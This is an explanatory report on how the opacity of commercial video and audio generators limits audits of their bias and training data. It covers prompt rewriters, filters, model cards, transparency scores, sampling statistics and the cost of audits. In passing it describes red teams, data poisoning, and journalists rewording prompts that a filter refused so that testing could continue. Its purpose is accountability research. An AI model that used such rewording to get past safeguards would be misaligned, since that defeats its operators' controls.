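# The opacity of commercial text-to-video and text-to-audio systems, and what it prevents auditors from learning about bias and training data

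## How text-to-video and text-to-audio systems work and what an auditor would need to see

Text-to-video systems turn a written description, called a prompt, into a short video clip. Text-to-audio systems turn a prompt into music, speech or other sound. Companies train the neural networks behind both on very large collections of recordings, and customers use the systems through an app, a website or an API (an interface for requests from other software). The companies publish little about the recordings, the networks or the surrounding software. Opacity here means the lack of outside access to a system's training data, its model, the surrounding software or the developer's internal test results.

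An audit is a systematic check of a system against a stated question. Auditors of video and audio generators often ask whether the outputs are biased, meaning that they treat groups of people, places or styles unequally, for instance by leaving some out or casting them in narrower roles. They also often ask which recordings are in the training data and whether the developer had permission to use them.

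An auditor also needs a baseline for measuring bias. If nine in ten generated surgeons are men, the auditor has to specify whether they are comparing that share with the real surgical workforce, an even split, or the model's training footage. Outsiders can usually make only the first two comparisons.

### The main systems in December 2026

In *Video generation in the Gemini API*, Google recommends Gemini Omni Flash as the default for video and keeps an older line, Veo 3.1, for jobs such as extending an existing scene. Version 1.2 of Omni Flash came out on November 5, 2026. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that Google AI Ultra subscribers get it in the Gemini app, while free users can try some of its features in two other Google products, Flow and Vids.

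Chinese companies make up much of the rest of the field. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a comparison test from the Chinese trade press in November 2026, covers Kuaishou's Kling 4.0, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Shengshu's Vidu Q4 Preview and Alibaba's Wan 3.0. MiniMax sells another video service, Hailuo. In the United States, Runway (2025) introduced its Gen-4.5 model in December 2025. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* also lists image models from Kling and MiniMax on its service, so a customer's request may pass through two companies' software before it reaches the model. OpenAI's Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), but The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes an effort to bring it back.

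Suno and Udio are the best-known music services, and ElevenLabs is a leading seller of synthetic speech. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page lists Google's model lines for music and speech, Lyria and Gemini Audio. Video models increasingly generate sound too. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) calls built-in sound a baseline expectation for video models in its summary of a November 2026 ranking. An audit of generated video may therefore have to cover voices and accents as well as faces.

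### From prompt to clip

If a customer types only "a surgeon", the system has to choose the surgeon's age, sex and skin colour, the hospital and the country. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* similarly describes the task as depicting what the prompt specifies and filling in whatever it leaves ambiguous. The bias auditors look for is mostly in how the system fills those gaps, a process that involves several pieces of software.

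The first step is often a language model that rewrites the prompt. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a tool that adds video description, camera motions, transcription and sound effects. It runs by default for Veo 2, but customers can switch it off. Runware, which resells access to Veo, lists the same feature as always active for Veo 3. Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. Udio also replaces artists' names with descriptive tags. *The Artist is Present* (Coelho, 2025) shows it replacing "Radiohead" with tags such as "male vocalist", "art rock" and "melancholic atmosphere". If a rewriter turned "a surgeon" into "a middle-aged man in blue scrubs" and the video model rendered that faithfully, the skew would come entirely from the rewriter.

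Gemini Omni has a step that may serve a similar purpose. It writes "thoughts" before it produces the video, and the API returns a summary of them. In one sample response in Google Cloud's *Generate videos from text prompts*, the text prompt is 26 tokens (word fragments) long and the thoughts are 453.

An input filter also checks the request before the rewriting, after it, or both. Google Cloud's *responsible ai and usage guidelines* lists categories that include violence, hate, sexual content, celebrities, children and third-party content. A refused prompt produces an error message, sometimes with a numeric code that corresponds to a category.

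The text then goes to an encoder, which converts it into embeddings: lists of numbers that represent words, images or sounds so that similar items lie close together. Developers train some embeddings on pairs of items from two media, so that a recording, for example, lies close to its description. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the example of MuLan, which learned from 44 million recordings and interprets prompts for Google's music model MusicLM. If the embedding for "surgeon" lies closer to "man" than to "woman", generation starts from that association. Auditors also often use embeddings to sort large numbers of clips. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that when the same embedding both guides a generator and scores its output, the system and the measurement can miss the same things.

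Most video models then generate the clip by diffusion. During training, an encoder compresses each clip into a smaller array of numbers, the latent h₀, and the training program mixes in random noise ε:

hₜ = αₜh₀ + σₜε

The weights αₜ and σₜ follow a schedule that gradually replaces the clip with noise as t increases. The network estimates the noise from the noisy latent, t and the clip's caption, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a new clip, the service starts from pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps, and decodes the result into pixels and sound. Veo 3 applies this process to video and audio latents jointly. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, including the starting noise.

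Many diffusion systems add a technique called classifier-free guidance, which tightens the link to the prompt. At each step the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it. The sampler uses

estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

with w above 1. As Modrzejewski and colleagues note, a larger w buys adherence to the prompt at the price of diversity. Guidance could therefore exaggerate a skew that the model has learned: if most surgeons in the training footage are men, a high setting may produce almost no women at all.

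Some audio systems work more like text chatbots and predict a sequence of tokens. One example is MusicGen, an open music model from Meta whose design is public. A component called a codec divides sound at 32,000 samples per second into frames of 640 samples, which gives 50 frames per second. Each frame is represented by four tokens, and each token has 2,048 possible values. Modrzejewski and colleagues calculate that this comes to 200 tokens for a second of music and 6,000 for a 30-second clip. A language model predicts the tokens from the prompt and the preceding tokens, and the codec's decoder turns the sequence back into sound. MusicGen staggers the four streams of tokens, which lets it generate a 30-second clip in about 1,500 steps. Newer systems often combine a language model that plans the song with a diffusion model that renders the audio. According to Coelho, Suno and Udio give little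 or no public detail on their models' internals.

Finally, an output filter screens the finished clips. Google Cloud tells customers that if they receive fewer videos than they requested, the filter has blocked some of them. This step can introduce its own bias. If the filter wrongly flags women's bodies as sexual content more often than men's, the customer will receive fewer women surgeons than the model generated.

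### From recordings to model

How a model depicts a surgeon depends on the recordings used to train it. Footage of surgery might come from television dramas, hospital advertising, stock libraries or videos that people post online, and each source typically shows a different mix of people. The developer cuts long recordings into short clips and discards many of them. For Veo 3, Google reports filtering videos for quality, safety and compliance, and removing near-identical items so that outputs do not follow particular training items too closely. A quality filter could easily keep a studio drama and drop phone footage from a rural clinic, leaving a narrower range of surgeons than the developer had gathered.

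Each clip also needs a text description, since the model learns from pairs of recordings and captions. Few recordings come with usable captions, so developers use other models to write them. Google used several Gemini models to caption the Veo 3 data at different levels of detail. Music developers also use models to write captions, because paired music and text are scarce. The captions determine what the finished system associates with each word. If the captioning model writes "surgeon" for men in scrubs and "nurse" for women in the same scrubs, the video model will learn to depict surgeons as men, even if the collection is balanced.

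Pretraining fits the network to all of these pairs by having it estimate noise or predict tokens. The network learns how often things occur together. It may also memorise some items closely enough to reproduce recognisable parts of them, so outsiders can look for traces of the training data in the outputs.

Many developers then fine-tune the model on preferred outputs. People compare clips, or a second model trained on human ratings scores them, and the developer adjusts the generator to maximise

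average reward − β × distance from the earlier model

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the generator's outputs have shifted, and β sets how strongly training penalises that shift. A related method, direct preference optimisation, skips the explicit reward and trains on pairs in which one output was the favourite. Either way, the raters' tastes enter the model. If they find one kind of face or operating theatre more believable, "a surgeon" will drift towards it, and a complete list of the training videos would give no hint of the reason.

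Google's own testing shows how hard it is to trace a result to the stage that caused it. Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in all, and sorted them by perceived skin tone, age and gender. It wrote that the model "appears to skew towards lighter skin tones" when the prompt does not specify race. The report gives neither the size of the skew nor its cause. Depending on the cause, a developer might need different footage, better captions, new instructions for raters or a change to the prompt rewriter to correct it.

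### What an auditor would need to see

The narrowest form of access is black-box access, in which an investigator sees only a model's outputs. *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests for whether a video was in a model's training data, assumes an investigator who can send text prompts and watch the results but has no access to the model's parameters, architecture or training data. A study that works this way is an output audit. It measures the service as customers use it, which is the right thing to measure for many questions about bias.

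An investigator's prior knowledge also affects what the outputs can reveal. Wang and colleagues distinguish investigators who have examples of videos both used and not used in training, those who have only videos known to be unused, and those who have only the video in question. A film-maker who suspects that a company trained on her work is usually in the last group. She also won't have the caption the developer attached to her film, so the researchers generate a substitute with a public captioning model.

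Some services add controls. The settings Google Cloud lists for Veo include a seed, a negative prompt (things to keep out of the clip), limits on showing people, and prompt rewriting. With a fixed seed, an auditor can change "surgeon" to "nurse" while holding the random choices constant, which makes it easier to attribute any difference between the clips to that word. But a seed makes Veo 3 only slightly more repeatable and does not guarantee the same clip, according to Google's *在 Gemini API 中使用 Veo 3 生成视频*, a Chinese-language developer guide.

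Access to model internals, or white-box access, allows more tests. An auditor who has the parameters can run the model without the rewriter and the filters, vary the guidance setting and inspect the embeddings. The auditor can also add noise to a particular video and measure how well the network estimates that noise. An unusually small error is some evidence that the video was in the training data. These tests are possible on models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, and gen-ai.news reports that one such model has reached the top three for video quality. However, the parameters do not include a list of the recordings used in training.

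With the training clips and captions, an auditor could search for a given work or count how many of the surgeons shown are women. The final dataset would still leave out whatever the filters removed, and might not show how the developer obtained each item. That information is in internal records, such as licences, download logs, filter settings, rewriter instructions, rating guidelines and blocked clips. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep these private.

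These forms of access are not interchangeable. An auditor with the complete training set but no access to the service could not tell which surgeons customers see, because the rewriter and the output filter act after training. The table below lists common audit questions and the minimum access needed to answer each.

| Audit question | Least access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the service mostly show surgeons as men, or with light skin? | Outputs only | Requires many clips and does not identify the cause |
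| Does prompt rewriting add to the skew? | Outputs with controls: a switch for rewriting, or the rewritten text | Where neither is available, the auditor needs internal records |
| Does the model itself have the skew, apart from the rewriter and filters? | Model internals | Does not separate the effects of footage, captions and raters |
| When a prompt names no group, does the output filter block some groups more than others? | Internal records, including the blocked clips | Customers can count missing clips but cannot see who was in them |
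| Can the system reproduce a recognisable part of a given recording? | Outputs only | Failure to reproduce it does not show that it was absent from training |
| Was a given recording in the training data? | Training data | Outputs and model internals can supply evidence, sometimes strong, but cannot rule a recording out |
| What share of the surgeons in the training footage are women? | Training data, with captions | Says nothing about material the developer discarded |
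| Did filtering or captioning create the imbalance? | Internal records, together with the unfiltered collection | Developers may not have kept the discarded material |
| Did the developer have permission to use the recordings? | Internal records: licences and download logs | Whether a use needed permission can remain a legal dispute |

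## What developers disclose, what they withhold, and why

Outsiders get most of their official information about these systems from model cards and system cards. Developers write these documents to describe their own product, its tests and its limits, and they decide what to leave out.

### What the cards contain

The table below compares the documentation for four systems: Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) for video and *Lyria 3* (2026) for music, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), and Amazon's 2025 technical report and model card for its speech model Nova Sonic. The Veo 3 column uses the original May 2025 card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also lists a January 2026 update to that card and a July 2026 card for Lyria 3.5. Nova Sonic reached end of life on September 14, 2026, according to AWS's *Nova Sonic* page, and Amazon now sells a successor.

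| | Veo 3 (video) | Lyria 3 (music) | Nova Sonic (speech) | Sora 2 (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Types only: audio, video, images | "Audio data" | Licensed, proprietary and publicly available data | Public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers |
| Amount of data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Languages in the data | Not stated | Not stated | "Multiple", without a list | Not stated |
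| Demographic make-up | Not stated | Not stated | "Diverse", without figures | Not stated |
| Captioning | By several Gemini models | Captions at several levels of detail, method not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bias tests | Skew towards lighter skin, without figures | None reported | By speaker age, gender and accent, without results | None reported |
| Outside testers | External red teams, unnamed | None named | Paid raters; a benchmarking firm for speed | OpenAI's Red Team Network |

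Google's statement on Lyria is the vaguest: "Lyria 3 was trained on audio data." Readers could already infer this from the fact that Lyria generates music. OpenAI is the most specific of the four. Besides public internet material and material from partners, it lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", so customers can learn that their own material may end up in the training data. But OpenAI does not name any website or partner, or indicate how much material came from each. Google's technical report on Veo 3 describes the quantity of training data only as "a large dataset".

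The same companies can be precise about other matters. In OpenAI's tests for nudity and sexual content that does not use a real person's likeness, Sora 2's output filters blocked 96.04% of unsafe clips and let through 96.20% of harmless ones. OpenAI does not break down the 3.8% of harmless clips that were blocked by who appears in them, so readers cannot tell whether the filters wrongly block women more often than men.

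Of the four cards, only the one for Veo 3 reports any findings of bias. Besides the skew towards lighter skin, Google DeepMind found that some words in prompts were "spuriously correlated with representation of particular demographics", but does not name the words or the groups. It also reports analysing the training data for representation, so it presumably has figures on who appears in the footage, but the card does not include them. Amazon gives Nova Sonic's speech-recognition error rates in five languages to one decimal place, but no results from its tests by age, gender and accent.

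Newer model cards do not always disclose more. The May 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the training data in nearly the same words as the Veo 3 card and contains no bias finding. Google may have fixed the skew, or it may have stopped testing for it or stopped reporting it. Other cards have no data statement of their own. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), which covers a speech model, refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general-purpose model it is based on, so anyone checking which accents were in the voice's training data has to start with a document about a different product.

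Several cards mention outside testers, but mostly for purposes other than testing for bias. OpenAI's external red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, looked for prohibited content such as extremism and sexual material. Amazon paid a vendor's raters to choose between two spoken replies at a time. Two outside firms, Scale AI and Artificial Analysis, ran capability benchmarks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Google does not say whether the external teams that tested Veo 3 looked at bias.

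### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to measure disclosure across companies is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern data, including the five largest sources of each kind of data, the total amount, and the make-up by language and subject. A company could earn many of those 20 points without naming any of the individual files in its data.

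The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, and only IBM gave external parties such as auditors access to it. xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data. Companies lost some points because they refused to disclose information. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, for example, gives Amazon no point for naming the customer data it trains on because the company does not disclose this.

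The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and added new ones. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba got 26, and the other two got 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years scored lower in 2025, and only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

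The index also includes no dedicated video, music or speech generator (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The researchers scored Google on Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI on o3, so those companies' results do not cover Veo, Lyria or Sora. Runway, Kuaishou, Suno, Udio and ElevenLabs are absent. The closest model on the list is Midjourney V7, which makes images. One image company's low score is weak evidence about a whole industry, although the cards in the table above would probably earn few of the twenty data points.

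### Developers that document their data

Some developers publish far more. In their review of music generators, Modrzejewski and colleagues describe reporting on training data as limited but note that some systems document their sources. One is Stable Audio Open, a model for sound effects and short pieces of music. Stability AI trained it on about 486,000 Creative Commons recordings from two public archives, Freesound and the Free Music Archive, and published a list crediting them. Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of licensed music and named the stock libraries Shutterstock and Pond5 as suppliers, but did not list the tracks. It acknowledged that the collection does not represent all musical cultures equally, but did not give each culture's share. Among speech companies, botario lists the public datasets behind its commercial speech services, with the licence for each.

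These developers had permission for what they used, which makes disclosure less risky. Stability AI had a further reason to disclose, since many Creative Commons licences require users to credit the creator. But developers who claim to have permission are not always open about their sources. According to The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro*, Google told reporters that it trained the model on material it "has a right to use" under its terms of service, partner agreements and the law, and would not share more. The mention of terms of service suggests that the sources may include YouTube uploads, but Google has not confirmed this. Musicians who accepted those terms years ago might not agree that they gave permission, and publishing a list of tracks would prompt that dispute.

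Small collections are also easier to document. Staff can check the licences on a few hundred thousand recordings, but developers may have no reliable ownership records to publish for hundreds of millions of clips from the open web. Stable Audio Open and MusicGen were both trained on fairly small, licensed collections, so it is unclear from these cases whether licensing or size mattered more for disclosure.

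The size of a training set is a much weaker excuse for withholding summary figures, such as the share of clips in each language, than for withholding a full list of its contents. A developer could draw 10,000 clips at random and have people identify the language in each. If 5% were in French, the true share would very likely be between about 4.6% and 5.4%, whether the full collection held a million clips or a billion.

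A company's customers may also affect how much it discloses. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on data and other inputs as the rest. Business buyers often want assurance that a product will not expose them to lawsuits, while people making clips for fun have less reason to ask.

### The arguments for secrecy

OpenAI has twice declined in public to explain what it trained Sora on. In March 2024 Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the data were "publicly available" and would not go into detail. Anyone can watch a publicly available video, whether or not its owner has agreed to its use in training. Later that year a Bloomberg journalist asked Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, whether OpenAI had used YouTube. Lightcap did not answer yes or no, and instead talked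 about a future system that would let creators opt in or out of training.

PetaPixel's *OpenAI Again Refuses to Say if It Used Your Content* argues that OpenAI's silence makes legal sense, because an answer could expose the company to liability, and that it amounts to an admission. The legal explanation is plausible, although OpenAI gave no reason of its own. But the silence does not show that OpenAI used YouTube, because a company that refuses all questions about its sources will give the same non-answer either way.

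Legal exposure is probably the strongest motive for secrecy. A list of files would let every film-maker and record label search for their own work, and a developer could face expensive lawsuits even if it eventually won them. This is a poor justification to the people whose work is on the list, since they cannot enforce their rights without knowing their work was used. The argument also hardly applies to totals. If Google published the share of Lyria's training music that is hip-hop or sung in Portuguese, no songwriter could identify a song from it. Totals by source, however, such as "40% from YouTube", could invite legal claims, so a developer could reasonably argue that answering Lightcap's question is riskier than publishing shares by language.

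Developers also argue that their data are a trade secret, and at least one has made this argument in court against a disclosure law. The argument has some force for a list of files, because choosing which clips to keep and how heavily to use each source can take years of experiments, and the list would give rivals much of the result. A breakdown by language would reveal less, though a competitor might still learn from it how little Hindi speech is enough to produce a convincing Hindi voice. Ranges such as "between 1% and 5%" would protect most of that information and still let an auditor see that Hindi was scarce.

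Contracts with data suppliers can also restrict disclosure. A film library might not want its other customers to know what it sold or for how much. Such a clause could justify withholding that supplier's catalogue and prices, but it would rarely stop a developer from publishing the share of each category in the whole collection, unless one supplier provided nearly all the material in a category. It also binds only developers that agreed to it, and they can ask for different terms next time. Google does not disclose the commercial deals behind Lyria 3, according to The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Lyria 3*. Meta has named its stock-music suppliers, which shows that not all such deals require secrecy.

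Privacy is a better reason to keep a file list from the public. Video and speech collections can include home videos, children and recognisable voices, and a public list of links would lead strangers to them. The developer could still show the list to an auditor bound to confidentiality. Publishing totals for each group carries little privacy risk if the developer merges very small groups, so that nobody can identify the only two speakers of a rare dialect.

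The misuse argument is that detailed disclosure would help attackers. Someone who knew which websites a developer collects from could plant altered videos there before the next collection, a tactic called data poisoning. A list of sources that included harmful material would also help people find it. These are reasonable grounds for withholding exact addresses, but knowing, for example, that 12% of a collection is documentary footage would not help anyone poison the data or find harmful material.

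These arguments support keeping some file lists private, but they give little support to withholding the rounded share of training data in each language, region or genre. A more practical objection is that these shares might be wrong. Software that identifies languages or accents is often less accurate for those with few recordings, and labelling people by skin tone or gender means guessing from appearance. But Google already makes such guesses when it tests Veo's outputs for bias, and it could do the same for a sample of the training footage and publish the error rates with the results. Embarrassment may be the larger obstacle, since a company that reported almost no African accents in its speech data would face questions about why it had not collected more.

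## How access through an app or API limits what can be measured

Because developers publish so few figures on bias, outsiders usually have to produce their own by auditing outputs. The rewriter and the filters affect every clip auditors see, so auditors can accurately describe what customers get and still be wrong about the model.

### Hidden prompts

A rewriter may produce different text each time it receives the same prompt. What the auditor observes is an average over all these hidden versions:

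P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(y | r)

Here x is the prompt the auditor typed, r is one possible rewritten prompt, and y is something in the clip, such as a woman surgeon. The first term on the right is how often the rewriter produces r. The second is how often the model shows y when it receives r.

Suppose the rewriter turns "a surgeon" into "a woman surgeon" 45% of the time and "a male surgeon" 35% of the time, and leaves the sex open in the remaining 20%. The model follows explicit instructions faithfully, but when the prompt leaves the sex open, it shows a woman in only a quarter of clips. The share of clips with women is then

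0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.50

The auditor sees an even split, although the model alone would produce three men for every woman. A developer might well design a rewriter this way to correct a known skew. The service's customers would get balanced results, but anyone using the same model without the rewriter would get skewed ones.

Rewriters can also create a skew. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied three image services that return their rewritten prompts: OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1.5, and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and submitted each one in English without naming a place, then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as Italian and Italy. The rewriters departed least from their default when the place was the United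 States. For Swiss and Nordic settings, they repeatedly inserted the same few words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet". At least one of a setting's ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of its prompts, even when the subject was politics or advertising.

To check whether the added words changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten ones to two open image models that have no rewriter. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos distinctive of the Australian pictures and pubs distinctive of the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the image models produced stereotyped items such as bindis from the original prompts too. This is good evidence that a rewriter can cause stereotyping by itself. But the main experiment covers only four English-speaking countries and one company's rewriter, and all the systems make still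 images.

An auditor could run the same experiment on video by giving a service's rewritten prompts to an open video model, but the rewritten prompts are hard to get. Google returns them for Veo only when the original prompt is short, and apps typically do not show them. Urman and colleagues had also planned to test xAI's image service, but xAI withdrew access to its revised prompts.

Even an open model may not give a clean baseline. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) found a larger demographic skew in image models that use a language model to interpret the prompt than in models that do not. Removing the default system prompt, a standing instruction to that language model, greatly reduced the demographic words the researchers could decode from the processed text. Auditors who download such a model still have to decide whether to treat the system prompt as part of it.

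### Missing clips

The output filter changes the result again. Suppose the model shows women in 50 of 100 clips, and the filter blocks 30% of the clips with women and 10% of the clips with men. It removes 15 women and 5 men, and customers see 35 women and 45 men. Women's share of the visible clips is 35 ÷ 80, or 43.75%. In general,

share shown = s(1 − b₁) ÷ [s(1 − b₁) + (1 − s)(1 − b₂)]

where s is the share of women before filtering, b₁ is the blocking rate for clips with women and b₂ is the rate for clips with men.

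The auditor cannot work backwards from 43.75% to the original 50%, because a model that showed women in 43.75% of clips, with a filter that blocked a fifth of all clips regardless of sex, would produce the same visible share and the same number of missing clips. If the service reveals how many clips are missing, the auditor can calculate a range. With 35 women, 45 men and 20 unknown clips, women's share before filtering was between 35% and 55%, which could mean a clear majority of men or a small majority of women. If the service replaces blocked clips without telling the customer, the auditor cannot calculate even this range.

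Input filters cause a similar problem because they keep some prompts from producing a clip. Even after Urman and colleagues retried refused prompts up to five times, DALL-E 3 refused 152 of the 8,960 prompts and GPT-Image refused 105, while Imagen refused none. The refused prompts were disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian settings. The totals are small, but an audit of how these services depict politicians would lose a much larger share of its sample than an audit of how they depict living rooms.

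Rewording a refused prompt can also change what a test measures. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* describes a test of nine prompts on Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. Sora 2 rejected three of the nine until the journalists edited them. In one, they replaced "politician in a suit" with "man in a suit". That was reasonable for testing whether the system could depict the Macarena, but it would have invalidated a test of whether the system depicts politicians as men, because the new prompt specifies a man.

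The app and the API can also behave differently. In the same test, Veo 3.1 flagged similar prompts when the journalists entered them in Google's Gemini app or its Flow video tool, but not when they sent them directly to the API. Researchers generally prefer APIs because they can automate requests and record the settings. But most people use apps, so an API audit of Veo may not describe the service they use.

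### The number of clips and their cost

Generation is random, so an auditor needs many clips for each prompt. The usual formula for estimating a share p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

To estimate a share near one half with a margin of 5 percentage points, an auditor needs 385 independent clips. Doing this for each of 20 occupations requires 7,700 clips from each system.

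Google's own test of Veo 3 used 16 clips per profession, so the margin of error for any single profession is about 25 percentage points, too wide to reveal much about surgeons, for example. The margin for the average across all professions is about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a general skew.

The table below gives the cost of 7,700 clips at Google's list prices, with eight-second video clips at 720p. The Veo and Lyria prices come from Google's August 2026 price list. The price for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released in November, comes from TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026).

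| Service | List price | Cost per clip | Cost of 7,700 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 per second | $3.20 | $24,640 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.10 per second | $0.80 | $6,160 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.07 per second | $0.56 | $4,312 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 per second | $0.40 | $3,080 |
| Lyria 3 Clip (30 seconds of music) | $0.04 per clip | $0.04 | $308 |
| Lyria 3 Pro (full song) | $0.08 per song | $0.08 | $616 |

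Prices have been falling. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30% cut from the previous version. An auditor can save more by choosing short clips at low resolution. Omni generates clips as short as three seconds and charges about $0.023 per second at 360p, so 7,700 clips cost about $530. Three seconds is usually enough to see who the surgeon is, though perhaps not how other people in the scene treat her. Clips made at cheap settings are also less representative of what customers see if most customers choose longer clips or a different model.

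Generating clips for the 20 occupations in five languages on Veo 3.1 would cost $123,200. Comparing two occupations takes about twice as many clips of each as estimating one alone, because both estimates contain random error. Measuring the difference between surgeons and nurses with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, for example, takes about 770 clips of each. A reviewer would also need about 17 hours to watch 7,700 eight-second clips once, not counting pauses to record answers, and a second reviewer would double that time.

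Refused requests mostly slow the audit. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, customers pay only for requests that succeed, but if filters blocked a fifth of all clips, the auditor would have to request about 9,600 to get 7,700.

A tempting way to save money is to ask for crowds. If one clip of a medical conference shows 25 surgeons, 16 clips give 400 surgeons, apparently more than enough. But those 25 people come from one rewritten prompt, one set of random choices and one scene. If the rewriter happened to add "a group of senior male surgeons", all 25 would be men, and the auditor would really have observed one choice by the rewriter. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

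effective sample = number of people ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of people per clip and ρ measures how alike people in the same clip are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With 25 people per clip and ρ at 0.5, the 400 surgeons are worth about 31 independent observations. The margin of error is then about 18 points, where a naive count would suggest 5.

Separate clips can have the same problem. Google Cloud lets customers request up to four Veo videos at a time. If the service rewrites the prompt once per request, all four clips share any detail the rewrite added. Requesting one clip at a time is safer.

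### Seeds, versions and regions

An auditor can estimate a share without a seed, because the 385 clips are meant to capture random variation. Seeds matter more for paired comparisons, such as "surgeon" against "nurse", and for repeating someone else's study.

Services differ in whether they let users set a seed. Google Cloud's *Generate videos with Agent Platform* says customers can set one in Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash to make videos reproducible. Pika, which resells Google's Lyria 3 music model, lists no seed setting for it, and OpenAI's sample response for a Sora video contains no seed. Even where a seed exists, it may not fix every random choice. Runware warns that Veo 3.1's prompt rewriter affects reproducibility. If the rewriter produces different text on the second run, the same starting noise will lead to a different clip.

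A change of version is harder to deal with, because the auditor may not notice it. From December 3, 2026, requests for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash go automatically to version 1.2, according to TrustList. An audit that began in November and finished in mid-December could therefore mix clips from both versions without any error message. Google announced that change, and it also warns in its price list that preview models, including Veo 3.1 and Lyria 3, may change before they become stable. But a company can also replace its rewriter or adjust a filter without renaming the model.

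Dated versions reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two snapshots of the standard Sora 2 model, from October 6 and December 8, 2025, alongside the general name "sora-2". If a study reports only "Sora 2", readers can't tell which snapshot it tested. Where no dated version is available, an auditor can rerun some prompts at the end of the study and compare the results with the first batch. This detects only large changes. With 385 clips in each batch, a measured share would have to differ by about 7 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

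What an auditor can measure also depends on the country they test from. OpenAI closed the first version of Sora to users in the United States on March 13, 2026 (*Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*). It planned to keep that version running in countries that did not yet have Sora 2, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI scales back Sora as it retires older video tools*. For some weeks, auditors in different countries could therefore have tested different models under the name "Sora". Differences in local law could also lead a company to filter a prompt in one country and allow it in another. A study conducted from a single university cannot detect these differences between countries.

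### Rate limits and terms of service

Companies also limit how many requests a customer can make in a given period. According to Google's price list, preview models may have tighter limits than stable ones. At 100 clips a day, for example, an audit of 7,700 clips would take 11 weeks. Google released version 1.2 of Omni and retired version 1.1 within four weeks, so an audit that slow might well outlast the version it tests. TrustList reports that Google doubled its limits for paying customers when it released version 1.2. Spreading the work over several accounts would be faster, but it may break the service's rules.

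Terms of service determine which methods an auditor can use without risking their account. Urman and colleagues collected all their data through official APIs under the providers' terms. This is the cautious choice because APIs are built for automated requests. A company can allow those requests and still forbid scripts that operate its app or copy clips from its website, so an auditor of the app would have to type in prompts by hand. At two minutes per clip, 7,700 clips would take more than 250 hours, so few people would attempt an audit of that size. For a service without a public API, manual testing might be the only permitted method.

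Terms of service can restrict an audit even when they allow automated requests. A ban on getting around safeguards might cover rewording refused prompts, which is an ordinary part of testing a filter. Training a classifier to sort the clips might also break a ban on using outputs to develop other models. How far such clauses could be enforced against a researcher depends on their wording, the country and any legal protection for research. In practice, a company that objects to an audit can close the researcher's account partway through.

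### The retirement of Sora

OpenAI's withdrawal of Sora shows how quickly an audited system can disappear. The company launched Sora 2 with a new app on September 30, 2025, and opened API access on October 6, according to TechInformed. On March 12, 2026, it added longer clips and higher resolution to the API. Twelve days later, it told developers it would shut the API down.

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26 and set September 24 as the closing date for the API. Its schedule covered every Sora 2 snapshot and listed no replacement. Developers had exactly six months' notice, the minimum OpenAI promises for generally available models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Six months is enough to finish an audit already under way, but a researcher who read about a finding in the summer would have had little time to design, fund and run a replication.

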